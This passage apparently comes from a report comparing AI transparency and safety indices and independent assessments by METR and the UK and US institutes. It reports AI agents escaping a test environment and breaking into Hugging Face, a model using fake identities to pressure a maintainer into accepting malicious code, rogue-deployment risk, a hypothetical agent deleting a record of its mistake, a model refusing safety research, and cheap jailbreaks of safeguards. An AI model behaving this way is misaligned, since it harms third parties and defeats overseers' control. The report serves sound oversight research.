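where, as before, *x* is a company's mark and *w* a weight. Stanford sets every *w* to 1, so *S* is simply the share of the 100 points that a company earned.

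### Equal weights are still a choice

Even when every indicator is worth one point, the team weights the topics by choosing how many indicators to write on each. In the 2025 Stanford index, data acquisition has 12 indicators, risks have five, and energy, carbon and water have three between them. A company that disclosed everything about data acquisition and nothing about risks would score seven points more on these two topics than a company that did the reverse.

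These numbers depend on editorial decisions. For 2025, Wan and colleagues merged three older topics (risks, limitations and trustworthiness) into the present five indicators, and added a topic with seven indicators on monitoring after release. They use separate indicators for the sources of licensed data and the payments for it, but only one for a company's test results on every kind of risk. If they had written separate indicators for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, the same system card could have earned Anthropic several points instead of one. EleutherAI also criticized the weighting, complaining that releasing a model and its training data earned only 3 of 100 points in 2023.

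An indicator affects the ranking only if companies differ on it. All 13 companies publish terms of use and a change log, and none discloses train-test overlap, so those three indicators could have any weight without changing the order. Companies differ most on the upstream indicators, where scores range from 0 to 34, compared with 5 to 28 on the model indicators, which include risks and safeguards. IBM leads OpenAI by 60 points overall, and at least 31 of those points come from upstream topics such as training data, computing power and cost.

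Wan and colleagues also average each company's percentage scores across 15 of the larger topics, which gives every topic the same weight however many indicators it has. Amazon then overtakes Google, and Meta overtakes DeepSeek, but the top four companies keep their places.

### Weights in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute gives its six domains equal weight, although the safety frameworks domain has four indicators and the information sharing domain has ten. If a grader weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each safety frameworks indicator would count for 4.2% of the overall score and each information sharing indicator for 1.7%. But graders weigh the indicators at their own discretion, so the real weights are unknown and may differ between graders. The institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency.

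Discretion lets a grader respond to circumstances. A missing biological weapons test matters much more for a frontier model than for a weak one, and a fixed weight can't reflect that. But it also means outsiders can't recalculate a domain grade with different weights.

Outsiders can reweight the domains, but this barely changes the ranking. Google DeepMind has a better grade than Meta in all six domains, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead. Counting only the letter grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety would keep the top four in the same order and move xAI from seventh to fifth.

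### Re-scoring the Stanford index on safety topics

The Stanford ranking changes more. The table below counts only three topics: risks, model mitigations (safeguards added in training, plus protection against model theft) and post-deployment monitoring, which includes incident reporting and coordination with governments. The safety scores are this report's calculation, made by converting the percentages Wan and colleagues published for each topic back into points.

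| Company | Published total (rank) | Risks, out of 5 | Mitigations, out of 5 | Monitoring, out of 7 | Safety score, out of 17 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 (1) | 5 | 4 | 7 | 16 (1) |
| OpenAI | 35 (7) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 (2) |
| Anthropic | 46 (4) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 (3=) |
| AI21 Labs | 66 (3) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 (3=) |
| Writer | 72 (2) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 (5) |
| Amazon | 39 (6) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 (6) |
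| Google | 41 (5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 (7) |
| Mistral | 18 (11) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 (8) |
| Meta | 31 (9) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 (9) |
| DeepSeek | 32 (8) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 (10) |
| Alibaba | 26 (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (11=) |
| Midjourney | 14 (12=) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (11=) |
| xAI | 14 (12=) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (11=) |

OpenAI moves from seventh to second, and Writer falls from second to fifth. OpenAI leads Anthropic because of the indicator on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI satisfies only two indicators in the whole index that Anthropic does not. The one on bug bounties is among these 17, and Anthropic missed it because it did not disclose key terms of its programme.

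A less extreme option than ignoring the other 83 indicators is to keep them but count each of the 17 safety indicators *k* times. OpenAI earned 12 safety points and 23 others, so its total becomes 23 + 12*k*. Google's becomes 35 + 6*k*, so OpenAI overtakes it once *k* is greater than 2. With a large enough *k*, OpenAI would also overtake every other company ahead of it except IBM.

| OpenAI overtakes | When each safety indicator counts more than | Safety's share of the total at that point |
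|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 times | 29% |
| Amazon | 2.3 times | 32% |
| Anthropic | 12 times | 71% |
| Writer | 19.5 times | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | 32 times | 87% |

Safety makes up 17% of the score under the published weights. Doubling or tripling the safety weights would reorder the middle of the ranking, but OpenAI would come second only if safety made up almost the entire score.

The result also depends on which topics count as safety. The indicator on risk thresholds, one of the most relevant in the index, is listed under release. With that topic's eight indicators added, IBM scores 24 points out of 25, AI21 Labs 18, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Writer 17 each. OpenAI drops to joint third, mainly because of indicators such as those on product roadmaps and distribution channels.

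Changing the weights does not correct shallow or false answers, so IBM keeps its doubtful point for the effectiveness of its safeguards. Only ten of the 17 indicators are among the 13 that match what outsiders need to know, and one of the other seven covers how users can send feedback. Changing the weights also cannot make up for a missing indicator, such as one on models that a company uses only internally.

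### How far the two indices agree

The table uses the Stanford index of December 2025 and the AI Safety Index of July 2026, which both score the same eight companies. It ranks these companies only against each other.

| Company | Stanford score (rank) | AI Safety Index score (rank) | Difference in rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (1) | 2.66 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 (2) | 2.01 (3) | 1 | 1 |
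| OpenAI | 35 (3) | 2.28 (2) | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 (4) | 0.47 (7) | 3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 (5) | 1.32 (4) | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 (6) | 0.87 (5) | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 (7) | 0.33 (8) | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 (8) | 0.65 (6) | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies. Here *D* is 18 and *n* is 8, so the correlation is 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79.

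Two random orderings of eight companies would agree this closely less than 3% of the time. But most of the agreement comes from both indices placing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other five. Among those five, the correlation is only 0.2. With so few companies, leaving one out can also change the overall correlation considerably, raising it to 0.93 without DeepSeek or lowering it to 0.68 without Anthropic.

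The dates also differ, because Stanford assessed the flagship models of May 2025, about a year before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. The Future of Life Institute's previous edition came out in the same month as Stanford's index but did not grade Mistral. For the seven companies in both, the correlation is slightly lower, at a little over 0.7.

A bigger limitation is that Stanford's top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) have no grade in the AI Safety Index. The comparison covers only companies that scored between 14 and 46 on the Stanford index, so it can't show whether the most transparent companies also have good safety practices. The correlation could have been as high as 0.92 if the institute's panel had graded those three above everyone else, or about −0.3 if it had graded them below everyone else.

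The institute reasonably leaves them out, because it selects companies at or near the frontier and IBM's Granite is well behind it. The middle of the Stanford ranking is therefore more useful to someone worried about catastrophic risk, because it contains the companies with the most capable models. This is also where a moderate change in the weights alters the order.

The safety scores calculated above have a correlation of about 0.66 with the AI Safety Index, which is lower than the correlation for Stanford's totals. It should be higher if weights were the main reason the two indices differ. Mistral largely explains the lower correlation. It comes last of the eight in the AI Safety Index but fourth on Stanford's safety topics, because of its three points for monitoring.

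### Evidence from ratings of corporate conduct

Investors have faced a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared the ratings of six agencies. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

The three economists sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

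- Measurement, where agencies assess the same category with different indicators, accounted for 56%.
- Scope, where one agency covers a category that another leaves out, accounted for 38%.
- Weight, where agencies differ on how much a category matters, accounted for only 6%.

A third index of AI companies suggests that their rankings also depend on how transparency is measured. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to find and score the public documentation of 50 AI models, for less than $3 in total. It placed xAI among the leading companies, with about 80% of the available points, whereas xAI came joint last on the Stanford index.

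The weights can't explain this gap. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of their total to critical risks and safety evaluations, but xAI earned none of Stanford's 17 safety points, so extra weight on safety would only lower its Stanford score. The gap more likely comes from differences in the models and marking rules. Stanford scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the later Grok 4.1. They also give credit for substantive information on a topic, while Stanford often requires one particular fact.

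The 6% figure may not carry over exactly to AI. The two main indices share fewer topics than the ESG agencies did, so scope probably explains more of their disagreement. Scope and weight also overlap, because leaving out a topic is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The 17-point safety score changes the scope of the Stanford index as much as it changes the weights.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency that rated a company well in one category tended to rate it well in others. The experts behind the AI Safety Index could have the same tendency. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, perhaps because its practices are better or because a good general impression influenced the grades. Outsiders can't test this while the individual grades remain confidential.

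For anyone trying to improve these indices, the ESG evidence suggests that better questions and stricter marking should come before finer weights.

### Alternatives to equal weights

Alternatively, experts can set the weights openly. In one method the OECD handbook describes, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the indicators. The objection is that no set of weights is correct. An expert who fears loss of control will distribute the points differently from one who fears biological weapons, so the ranking will depend on which experts the organisers invite.

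Even weights chosen with safety in mind can have odd results. Mamirov and colleagues' scheme gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks a combined weight of 5%, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) 4%, and the training dataset 7%. A company that disclosed nothing about weapons could more than make up the loss by describing its training data.

The weights also influence which gaps look largest. Mamirov and colleagues rank the gaps by points lost across all the models, and deception comes first with 148 points lost. Deception is worth four points per model, so the 50 models could lose up to 200. The results of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, are worth one point per model, so they would account for only 50 lost points if every developer left them out.

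The chosen weights also add less emphasis on safety than they appear to. Of the 36 items in the published scheme (the paper's text mentions 23), 14 concern critical risks or safety evaluations. Those 14 items make up 45% of the total under the chosen weights, and would make up 39% under equal weights.

An index could also set minimum requirements that points elsewhere can't offset. Suppose it required a company to publish the results of its risk tests, show how well its safeguards work and name its outside evaluators. Based on Stanford's marks, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI would pass, and Writer would fail despite its 72 points. Only IBM would pass if companies also had to disclose the terms on which outsiders tested the model before release, and no company would pass if its safeguard tests had to be reproducible as well.

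The result therefore depends on where someone chooses to set the minimum standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, sets a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already use. This answers the complaint that a standard is unrealistic, but it can't require anything that no company does yet. Minimum requirements also give companies little reason to go further, and their value depends on how well the answers are marked. For example, IBM would pass the test on safeguards with an answer that contains no results.

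Unlike both indices, FAR.AI's leaderboard is based on attacks on the models themselves. Its researchers measured the cost of making each of four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the researchers' attacks, but breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. Google ranks in the top three of the eight companies on both indices, and no reweighting of its disclosures would have revealed the weakness of Gemini's safeguards.

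An index can also multiply topic scores instead of adding them, which is a softer version of setting a minimum. The United Nations has done this in its Human Development Index since 2010. A company with 90% on one topic and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50%, but a geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together) of 30%. A zero on any topic makes the total zero, so if safety were a topic, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI would all score zero overall. This would penalise a serious gap but hide any difference between the three companies.

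The remaining option is to publish a profile of scores by topic, without a total. Readers would see that Writer earned every point on computing power and 40% of the points on risks, and could decide for themselves which matters. Both indices already publish such profiles beside their totals. Without the total, an index would probably get less press coverage, and each company could advertise its score on its best topic.

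A profile combined with a few minimum requirements seems the best choice for judging catastrophic risk, because nobody has to decide how to weigh disclosures about water use against disclosures about weapons tests. The result could still be as easy to report as a score of 95, for example "Three of 13 companies meet the minimum for safety disclosure", and a company would find it much harder to improve its standing by describing its data centres.

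## METR's 2026 risk assessment inside four companies

Reweighting the public answers in a transparency index cannot provide information about a model that only a company's engineers use. METR gained access to such models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and published the results in May as its Frontier Risk Report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

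METR did not score the companies and tried not to invite comparisons between them. The terms of access matter as much as the conclusion to anyone studying disclosure, because they determined what METR could see and what it could publish.

### The 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report

METR had tried a narrower version of the exercise the year before, when it reviewed a risk report from Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude models would autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report that October with METR's review and one by its own staff.

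According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the report on 20 August, along with the version it proposed to publish, so the team could see exactly what Anthropic proposed to leave out. The team also read an unredacted internal critique of the report, samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds.

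METR then sent Anthropic ten assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything a researcher would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities. METR published the list, but Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, so observers learn less from it about what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that the company meant to mislead anyone. A scorecard would probably have recorded the first answer,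 because index makers who write back to a company mostly do so to decide whether an answer earns its point.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

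METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The proposal for AI Assurance Levels therefore classes this kind of review as the lowest level of audit.

The review was more successful at checking what Anthropic withheld. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR read the missing text and judged the cuts reasonable. METR did recommend that Anthropic summarise some of the evidence it had cut on how far Opus 4 differed from other models. The final report doesn't give a figure for the increase in computing power, but it states that Anthropic shared an estimate with METR.

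An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could inspect the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, and it made no changes to the text.

This kind of exchange had become more routine by the following spring. For METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions. But in both reviews, Anthropic chose the claims and made the case for them, and METR criticised the result.

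### What the four companies provided

METR built the case itself in the 2026 pilot. It had already told supporters in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it wanted to extend risk assessment across the industry. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including raw chains of thought.

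Access to internal models matters because a company can use a model before announcing it. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview about a week into the window, and the company announced the model three weeks after it closed. Someone scoring public documents during the window could not have known that the model existed. An assessor entitled to see a company's strongest internal model can at least ask for it.

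The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them, how the companies monitored that use, and how quickly progress was moving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds incidents that companies reported to METR privately, facts about the models' internal design, and statements about how the companies had trained the models' reasoning. These vary in strength as evidence. METR could run a model and observe what it did, but it had to place some trust in a company's statement about how the model had been trained.

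METR assessed each company as a whole and did not tie its work to a product launch, so it can repeat the exercise on a schedule. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026. A public index also appears on a schedule, but it can only cover what the companies have published by then.

Companies that share this material take a risk. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds the secrets of four competitors is an attractive target, so a company that hesitates to share its secrets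 may have better reasons than avoiding scrutiny.

### How the pilot compares with the eight needs

The table sets what METR says it received against the eight kinds of information that outsiders need.

| What outsiders need to know | What METR received | What a public index can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the strongest model can do | Use of the strongest internal models, and private information about their abilities | Published results, mostly for released models |
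| 2. How hard testers tried to draw it out | The chance to run its own tests and read the models' raw reasoning | Companies' descriptions of their methods |
| 3. How the model tends to misbehave | Private reports of misbehaviour, and its own observations | Tests and incidents that companies chose to publish |
| 4. How well the safeguards hold up | Private information about how companies monitor their own AI agents | General descriptions and some test results |
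| 5. How secure the weights are | Not among the kinds of information METR lists | General descriptions of precautions |
| 6. What would stop a release, and who could stop it | Not among the kinds of information METR lists | Published thresholds and some decision-making rules |
| 7. What has gone wrong | Incidents involving AI agents, some reported privately | Reporting policies and published incidents |
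| 8. Who has checked, and what they saw | METR's own account of its access and its limits | Evaluators' names and terms, where companies disclose them |

No public index could have supplied four of these things: hands-on use of an unreleased model, that model's raw reasoning, the privately reported incidents, and the private details of internal monitoring. Stanford and the Future of Life Institute both publish the evidence behind their scores, so anything a company tells them also reaches its competitors, and possibly people who want to break its safeguards. An index could ask companies to describe their internal models, but a description would not let anyone check whether it was accurate.

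An index can meet the last of the eight needs fairly well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked companies whether outside evaluators could publish without approval, could publish after a review with possible redactions, or had to leave publication to the company. The answers help readers decide how much weight to give an evaluation, though they don't reveal what the evaluators found.

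The pilot also covered only some of the needs listed, dealing with AI agents that might cause harm from inside a company. It did not set out to judge whether a customer could use a model to make a biological weapon, so a biosecurity official would learn more from a good model report.

METR drew on companies' system cards, tests of public models and published research as well as confidential material. If companies had published less, METR would have had to spend more of its one-month window establishing basic facts.

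### What the companies could keep out of the public report

METR drew on its own tests and analysis to write a private report for each company, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could release, and METR wrote a single public report on all four.

METR sent the companies a near-final draft a week before publication. It presented this as notice, not a request for approval, though it made small corrections and additions in response to comments. The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval.

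METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows what a company might remove under the older terms. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The new terms let companies control the release of their own facts but left the conclusions to METR. Suppose Northlake had taken part, and its private report described an agent that deleted the record of its own mistake. Northlake could have refused to let METR publish the episode, or asked METR to leave out the company's name. If METR considered the episode highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, it would state in the public report that something was missing. Otherwise readers would not know that Northlake had removed anything.

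METR admits that its choice of which redactions to flag was subjective. It also says that it did not flag the companies' removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims. The 2025 review served readers better in this respect, because Anthropic had marked every cut and METR had commented publicly on the cuts.

A company could also withdraw for any reason until it had approved the release of some non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Such withdrawals could make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose six companies join a later round, METR's private findings on three are alarming, and two of those three withdraw. Readers would see alarming findings at one of four companies (25%), when the true share was three of six (50%).

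Letting companies leave silently seems sensible for a first attempt. The process had no established template, and a cautious company might have refused to join if leaving meant bad publicity. All four companies named in the report stayed, and METR saw material it would not otherwise have seen. Silent exit would be harder to defend in a regular assessment that governments or investors relied on, because the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave.

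### METR's dependence on the companies

METR acknowledges in a footnote to its summary of findings that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR needs strong working relationships with the companies, and this influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. For example, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction.

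METR also held back some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful evaluator leaves out weak claims, but one with a right to the evidence could have kept investigating until each claim was either solid or clearly wrong. METR had to consider whether pressing the point was worth straining its relationship with the company. Outsiders can't tell how often METR left claims out or which companies benefited.

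METR gets most of its funding from donations, accepts no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies to run their models. A company could withdraw both the credit and METR's access, and METR can't study an unreleased model without its developer's permission.

METR stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot an excellent step forward. It also wants future assessments, by itself or by others, to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public. With a fixed list, the assessor would not have to bargain over each item, and it would be clear when a company refused to disclose one.

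### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

METR had limited access for its investigation. Before the results appeared, it had listed what such an investigation would need, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Readers' comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quote the terms METR got. OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises, then invited METR back twice. METR could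 not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers. Some readers objected that the investigation covered only one week of activity and that OpenAI could redact the findings.

OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out the reasons that each of them reported:

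- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work, and said the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked.
- Balesni said OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

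According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni also wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied doing.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they believe they never went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They add that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

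OpenAI rejects this account and says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and that it remained committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

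OpenAI's statements leave METR's role in the dismissals unclear. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

The public evidence does not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for cooperating with METR. Korbak's account of a conversation is evidence, but he is a party to the dispute, and no document confirms what OpenAI told him. Wang's stated reason had nothing to do with evaluators. An employee can also support outside scrutiny and still share something improperly. But OpenAI has not specified the policy violations it refers to, so outsiders cannot check its version either.

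There is also no sign that the dismissals ended METR's access. About three weeks later, on 22 October, METR published a study in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing an internal OpenAI safety system. Some or all of the testing may have happened before the dismissals, so the study is only weak evidence about OpenAI's attitude afterwards.

The dispute does expose a weakness that METR's written terms can't fix. Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees who answer questions, correct misunderstandings and mention problems that nobody asked about. Anthropic's corrected answer in 2025 came from this kind of exchange. But the company being evaluated decides what its employees may share. If the rules are unclear and the penalty is dismissal, a sensible employee will say less, even if every dismissal so far was justified. The three researchers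 say that their former colleagues have become afraid. They give no example of anyone withholding information from an evaluator, but an evaluator would find that very hard to notice.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would protect both the company's secrets and its staff, and could specify who may speak to an evaluator and about which subjects. A law requiring audits would go further, because companies could no longer refuse access or end an audit partway through, but auditors would still need employees who felt free to talk to them.

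## Testing and disclosure through the UK and US government institutes

METR has to negotiate for access to unreleased models. Two government bodies that test the same companies' models have more official standing, but they also depend largely on the companies' consent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

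### Agreements in place of legal powers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations" in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

CAISI also has agreements with AI companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Three more companies signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

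| Company | Announced arrangement with CAISI | Announced arrangement with AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration |
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Research agreement, expanded in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Partnership, May 2026 |
| xAI | May 2026 | None among AISI's posts up to October 2026 |

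Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes at the same time. Its *Advancing AI evaluation* describes joint work to test Microsoft's frontier models and assess their safeguards. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* also describes research on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations.

Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers are missing from these announcements. The institutes can still test any model with public weights, because they can download it without the developer's permission. In July 2026 AISI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both developers got an F for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index. AISI's test gives outsiders evidence of the models' abilities, which they can't get from a grade for missing documentation.

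### What companies hand over and what becomes public

CAISI's agreements allow it to test models before and after release. Companies frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of the government can take part.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI can switch off developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity because it is a "trusted testing partner". For its recent research on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it also had access to the models' full chains of thought. It has attacked the internal monitoring systems of frontier developers to find their weaknesses. This work gives it good evidence on several things outsiders need to know about, including abilities, elicitation, misbehaviour and safeguards, but it knows much less about how the companies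 trained their models.

The two institutes differ more in what they publish. NIST reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Its announcement doesn't name those models, give any results, or set a rule for what CAISI may publish. Readers learn that the government has tested models, but this is reassuring only if they already trust CAISI.

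AISI regularly publishes results, including unfavorable ones, for named models. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The companies' terms evidently let AISI publish unfavorable results at least some of the time, but outsiders can't tell how often it withholds them.

### A pre-release test of Claude Opus 4.5

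AISI's work on Claude Opus 4.5 is an example of how a pre-release assessment reaches the public. Anthropic gave the institute a version of the model saved before release, and AISI tested whether it would sabotage safety research if an AI company used it as a coding assistant. AISI considers this kind of test much harder than a test of ability, because it has to establish what a model will do when given the chance to misbehave.

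Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested the snapshot and three other models. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four, but the snapshot often refused to help with safety research. Refusals are less worrying than sabotage because the user can see them, but they would still be a nuisance to a company that relies on its models for safety work.

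AISI posted its first results on 26 November 2025, two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The technical report followed on 1 April 2026, four months after the release. These dates don't show how long AISI had access to the snapshot. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they gave outside testers three weeks at most.

Because the snapshot stayed private, outsiders can't measure how far the finished model differs from the version AISI tested, though anyone can pay to use the finished model and run similar tests on it. If Anthropic's later training changed the model's behaviour, both the reassuring result and the refusals could be out of date. A careful account of a pre-release test should therefore state how the tested version differs from the released one, and only the company can supply that information.

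### The July 2026 test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI compared two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, asking them to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. In ten of these runs, a model acted on the real internet against people and organisations unconnected to the test.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

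AISI published its incident report on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem, and was frank about its own part in it. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the companies' cyber filters. In some runs it had also mistakenly told the model that the intended solution was off limits. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within about an hour.

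Anthropic said much less at first. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. This was a fair point about the test, but the statement did not explain why Anthropic's model had deceived people.

### The two accounts published in October

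On 23 October the institute and the company each published a study of the model's behaviour. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read versions without the sensitive details. The public could read the findings and short extracts from the transcripts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 (21%) in which Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the test. Together with the one run by GPT-5.6 Sol, this matches the total of ten that AISI reported in August.

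Both teams then replayed the incident in simulations, with no connection to the real internet, and changed what the model knew. Their results at first seem to conflict:

| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the replay started | Early in the run, or midway through or late in the attack | Just before the model submitted the malicious code |
| Information added | A note in the model's earlier reasoning that real people might be harmed, or signs that the developers were real | Up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test |
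| Result | Early on, the note cut the share of replays in which the attack began from 83% to 13%. Later, only 5% stopped even when the developers were clearly real | With all 16 clarifications, the model continued in every run. With an added instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 |

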